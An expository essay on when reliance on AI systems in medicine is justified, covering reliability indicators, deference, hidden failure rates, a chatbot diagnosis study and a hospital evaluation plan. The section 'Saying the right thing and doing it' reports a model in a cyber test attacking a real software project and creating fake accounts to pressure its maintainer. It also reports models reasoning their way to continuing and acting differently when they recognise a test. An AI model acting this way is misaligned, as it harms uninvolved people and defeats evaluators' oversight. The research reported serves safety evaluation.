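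One objection to Magnus's argument is that he used a version of ChatGPT that is now very old. A more lasting one is that the argument applies mainly to a person alone at a chat window. He doubts that error rates can help, because they vary with the topic and the wording, and because companies keep changing their chatbots. But a hospital can insist on a fixed version and measure its error rate on the hospital's own cases. Magnus accepts that there may be methods besides the five he surveys, and that his survey doesn't prove chatbots untrustworthy.

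### Many signs of reliability

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, offers a method suited to institutions, which he calls computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true outputs most of the time. Nobody has to see inside it. The evidence comes from many "reliability indicators", which he sorts into three types:

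- technical performance, such as low error rates and a history of success with the same methods
- scientific practice, such as the use of expert knowledge and a good fit with accepted theories
- social assessment, such as debate and the replication of results by other researchers

Durán compares this to how scientists came to rely on microscopes. Their makers applied the laws of optics, trained observers knew what they were looking at, and other scientists could accept or reject the observers' reports.

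The best argument for using several types of indicator is a system that performed very well technically but reached an absurd conclusion. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained an image network on about 1,850 ID photos to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces, and reported an AUC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that about 95% of the classifications were right, but AUC measures how well a system ranks the photos, not how many it classifies correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had probably found some real difference between the two original sets of photos. But who counts as a criminal depends on laws and courts, and Durán points out that the system had no basis in what researchers know about crime. It therefore fails on scientific practice despite its high AUC.

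Durán uses the case to argue that looking inside the network wouldn't help, because explaining how it sorts faces doesn't justify calling anyone a criminal. He is right about the justification, but internal evidence can still expose a bad system. He concedes in a footnote that someone who examined the features the network used could object that none of them was scientifically relevant.

He doesn't say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, which is the main weakness of his account. A new system might predict a poorly understood disease very accurately without any theory to support it, and a hospital and a vendor could apply the same list and reach opposite conclusions. "Most of the time" is also a low standard for medicine, and Vandenburgh would also require that the particular answer could not easily have been wrong.

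Durán stresses that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' best judgment. This disagreement shows that hospitals there needed their own evidence of the system's reliability, though it doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

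### Knowing where a system's competence ends

A doctor who knows that a system is generally reliable still can't tell whether today's answer is one of the bad ones. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, therefore think accuracy is not enough to justify relying on an answer in high-stakes work. The system must also show "epistemic humility" by making clear when an answer is uncertain or outside its competence, and what the user should do about it. A standard warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't count, because it is the same for every answer. Declining to answer helps only if the system does it at the right times. They also require that users be able to inspect and contest an answer, and that the system not disregard what users know from experience.

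Karnatak and colleagues consider all these conditions necessary, which seems too strict. Suppose a system reads one kind of blood slide, gives only "positive" or "negative", with no explanation or sign of uncertainty, and has been right 99.9% of the time in the hospital's own checks. A laboratory could reasonably use it if staff knew which slides it couldn't handle. A system doesn't have to signal its own limits if the people using it know them. The conditions are more convincing for a general chatbot, because people can ask it about anything and nobody can list its limits in advance.

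### When to defer

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses the view that when a doctor disagrees with a system that is right more often than she is, she should set aside her own reasons and adopt its answer. The argument is that mixing in her own judgment will make her wrong more often.

Suppose the system is right about 950 of 1,000 patients, and the doctor overrides it for 60 of them. If it was wrong about 40 of the 60 and she corrects all 40, she also replaces 20 right answers with wrong ones, so the number of right answers rises to 970. If it was wrong about only 20 and she corrects those, the number falls to 930. Overriding raises the total only if more than half of her overrides are right. Since the system is wrong about 5% of patients overall, it must be wrong more than ten times as often in the cases she overrides.

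Some evidence suggests that doctors find it hard to decide whether to rely on an AI system. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model only marginally improved physicians' diagnoses. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. These results support deferring to the AI, at least on tests like these, but on a ward the doctor may notice something that nobody has told the system.

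Lange rejects complete deference, partly because doctors who stop reasoning for themselves may lose their skills and partly because a system can overlook evidence that the doctor has. He proposes that she defer by default, but hold back or reconsider in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the area in which the system has been tested.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making certain errors.
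3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. She has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange's rule is closer to complete deference than his description of it suggests. He describes the system's answer as one reason to be weighed with the doctor's own, but under the rule her reasons count only when one of the exceptions applies. The fourth exception is easy to abuse, because a doctor who dislikes an answer can nearly always think of something the system may have missed. A hospital can address this by recording every override and later checking whether the doctor or the system was right.

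### What an average hides

All these positions depend on knowing how reliable the system is, and average accuracy can be a poor guide to that. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability must define failure, state the conditions of use, and include evidence gathered under those conditions.

Many AI systems now carry out long tasks in which one mistake can ruin the result. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the probability of completing 20 steps in a row is

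$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

For a 95% chance of completing all 20, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying like this without evidence of independence. The result depends heavily on how the failures are distributed, even though every step succeeds in 95% of tasks in each row below:

| How failures are distributed | 20-step tasks completed without a failure |
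|---|---|
| Always in the same tasks | 95% |
| Independently | 36% |
| Never two in the same task | 0% |

Real failures probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would raise the share of tasks that succeed above 36%. The system may also notice and repair some mistakes. If it repaired half of them, each step would effectively succeed 97.5% of the time, and 60% of tasks would succeed if failures were independent. Developers should therefore measure how often whole tasks succeed instead of calculating it from single steps.

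Repeating tasks can also show that two systems with the same average accuracy differ in consistency. Suppose one system always succeeds at 90% of tasks and always fails at the rest, while a second has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Both average 90%. But if each attempts every task five times, the first gets all five right on 90% of the tasks, and the second on only about 59% (0.9⁵). The first is easier to use safely, because people can learn which tasks to avoid.

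Rare failures are hard to rule out. By the calculation used earlier for perfect scores, after 300 trials without a failure we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A hospital that used the system for 10,000 patients a year could still see up to about 100 failures a year. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Accuracy also treats all errors as equally bad. Pan and colleagues suggest multiplying the probability of a failure by its average severity. Suppose one system makes errors in 5% of cases, each doing one unit of harm, and another makes errors in 1% of cases, each doing ten units. The second system is more accurate, but its expected harm per case is 0.10, twice the first system's 0.05. This measure can also mislead, because a short test may not include the rare disaster that accounts for most of the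 harm.

Finally, an average can hide a group of people whom the system serves badly. Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 90% of patients correctly in both a large group and a small one, and the hospital then introduces a system:

| | Large group (900 patients) | Small group (100 patients) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone, correct | 810 | 90 | 900 (90%) |
| Doctors with the system, correct | 873 | 77 | 950 (95%) |

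The hospital gains 50 correct diagnoses overall, but the small group loses 13. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, warn that the usual measure of human-AI teams can miss such losses because it only compares the team's total errors with those of the person or the AI alone. They note that a poor doctor and a poor system can also pass if they make slightly fewer errors together than either does alone. They therefore treat past success on this measure as one of Durán's reliability indicators, not as sufficient evidence.

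### From the test to the public

In the experiment by Bean and colleagues described at the start, people and models together did worse than either alone. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group, which mostly used search engines and trusted websites. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a model, which implies that the control group succeeded a little under half the time.

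The conversations show where the models' advantage was lost:

| | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Mentioned in conversations with participants | Named by participants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | below 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | below 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | below 34.5% |

Some of the loss came before the model had made a useful suggestion, often because people left out symptoms. At least as much came afterwards. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Participants had to choose among them, and 38.7% of the conditions they finally listed were correct, which is little better than chance. In an extreme case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the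 other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Choosing the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, matters more to a patient than naming the disease, and here the gap between the models alone and people using them was smaller. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Bean and colleagues also tried two cheaper tests, and neither predicted well how people would do with the models. The models' scores on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to people's results with them. When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and its results didn't show which scenarios real people would find difficult.

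The participants weren't ill, and the experiment took place between August and October 2024. A newer test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used written cases without human users, so it is not a replication. It covered 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results, and doctors decided how urgently each patient needed care. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), in more than half of the emergencies ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

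When friends or family in the case played down the symptoms, recommendations for borderline cases were more likely to shift, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). That ratio would raise a 10% chance of a shift to about 57%, though the estimate is imprecise. So even a more recent product, tested without the difficulties of real conversation, could give different advice because of remarks that don't change the patient's condition.

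To close the gap, systems would have to take better patient histories. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history matched the one finally accepted.

### Saying the right thing and doing it

AI systems increasingly act as well as answer questions, and a system that correctly answers questions about conduct may not act accordingly. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.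 In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who was not involved in the test, into accepting it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation so that the model could not affect the real project. They edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue. When asked with about four such additions in the summary, the model usually said that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. When allowed to continue, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

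Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would do harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

Mythos 5 also often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred this from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was hardly evidence either way. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured continuing. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded completing tasks too strongly, but had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

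Tests of conduct have their own weakness, because models may notice they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 further simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. But when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often but also recognised the test much more often, so the researchers can't tell how much the models' conduct has improved.

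Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and behaves well in all of those, but misbehaves in 30% of the rest. Testers will see it misbehave in 6% of runs. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, it could misbehave 30% of the time.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have behaved better if it had treated the targets as real. Järviniemi and colleagues still count such attacks as important evidence, because the model in the original incident also said, wrongly, that its target was simulated.

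Even when the rate is zero, the reasons for it matter. In GPT-5.5's reasoning, the stated reason for not completing an attack was mostly a practical obstacle, while in Opus 5.5's it was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Systems with the same score could therefore behave very differently once the obstacles disappeared. All these results come from cybersecurity exercises and may not carry over to medicine. But a hospital that wants to know whether a system will alert a doctor when it is unsure should count how often the system does so instead of asking it whether it would.

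### A decision about the 95% system

The evidence that a hospital needs from the medical system that scored 95% depends on what an error would cost and who would catch it. Here are three possible uses:

| | Low stakes | Middle stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Drafting practice questions for students | Suggesting diagnoses to a doctor | Telling patients at home whether they need emergency care |
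| Who would catch an error | A teacher who checks each draft | The doctor, some of the time | Possibly nobody |
| Evidence to ask for | The exam score and a check of about 50 drafts | Results on local patients, by group, for doctors with and without the system | A randomised trial with real patients, counts of missed emergencies and continuous monitoring |

For the practice questions, it hardly matters how the system works or whether it understands medicine. If correcting the drafts takes the teacher longer than writing the questions herself, the hospital can stop using the system.

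To test the system as a doctor's assistant, the hospital could take a random sample of past patients whose diagnoses later tests confirmed. With 600 patients, the margin of error would be about 2 points at 95% accuracy. The hospital should add patients from small groups until each group has about 200, which gives a margin of about 4 points at 90% accuracy. Doctors should record their own diagnosis before they see the system's, so that the hospital can compare the accuracy of the doctor, the system and the two together. The developer should say which cases the system can't handle, and the hospital should check that the system flags them.

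A system that advises patients at home needs much more testing. If 2% of users have an emergency, the hospital would need about 15,000 users to collect 300 emergencies. Even if the system missed none of the 300, its true miss rate could be almost 1%, or about 20 missed emergencies a year among 100,000 users. The hospital can start more safely by having volunteers act out written cases, many of them emergencies, but it shouldn't replace the volunteers with simulated patients.

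A randomised trial should follow. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes one on a suitable scale, although it tested a tool for clinicians. The trial randomly assigned 103 clusters, based on the treating clinical officers, to work with or without a language model, and analysed 9,347 patient visits. Randomising by clinician is sensible because a clinician who learns from the system while treating one patient may treat the next one differently.

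The hospital should also decide in advance how many missed emergencies would make it withdraw the system. It should count users as well as incidents, because three incidents among 300 users is a much higher rate than three among 30,000. Pan and colleagues add that evidence can become outdated when the model, its instructions or its tools change, so the hospital would have to repeat the affected tests after an update.

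High standards can also harm patients, who have to decide what to do without the system until it meets them. Suppose that people without the system fail to seek urgent care in 10% of emergencies, and people with it in 5%. Among 100,000 users with 2,000 emergencies, the system would prevent 100 of the 200 failures, even though its miss rate would be far above 1%. If it also sent thousands of healthy people to a crowded emergency department, the resulting delays could cancel the benefit. The trial therefore has to compare what happens to patients with and without the system, including those who never needed urgent care.
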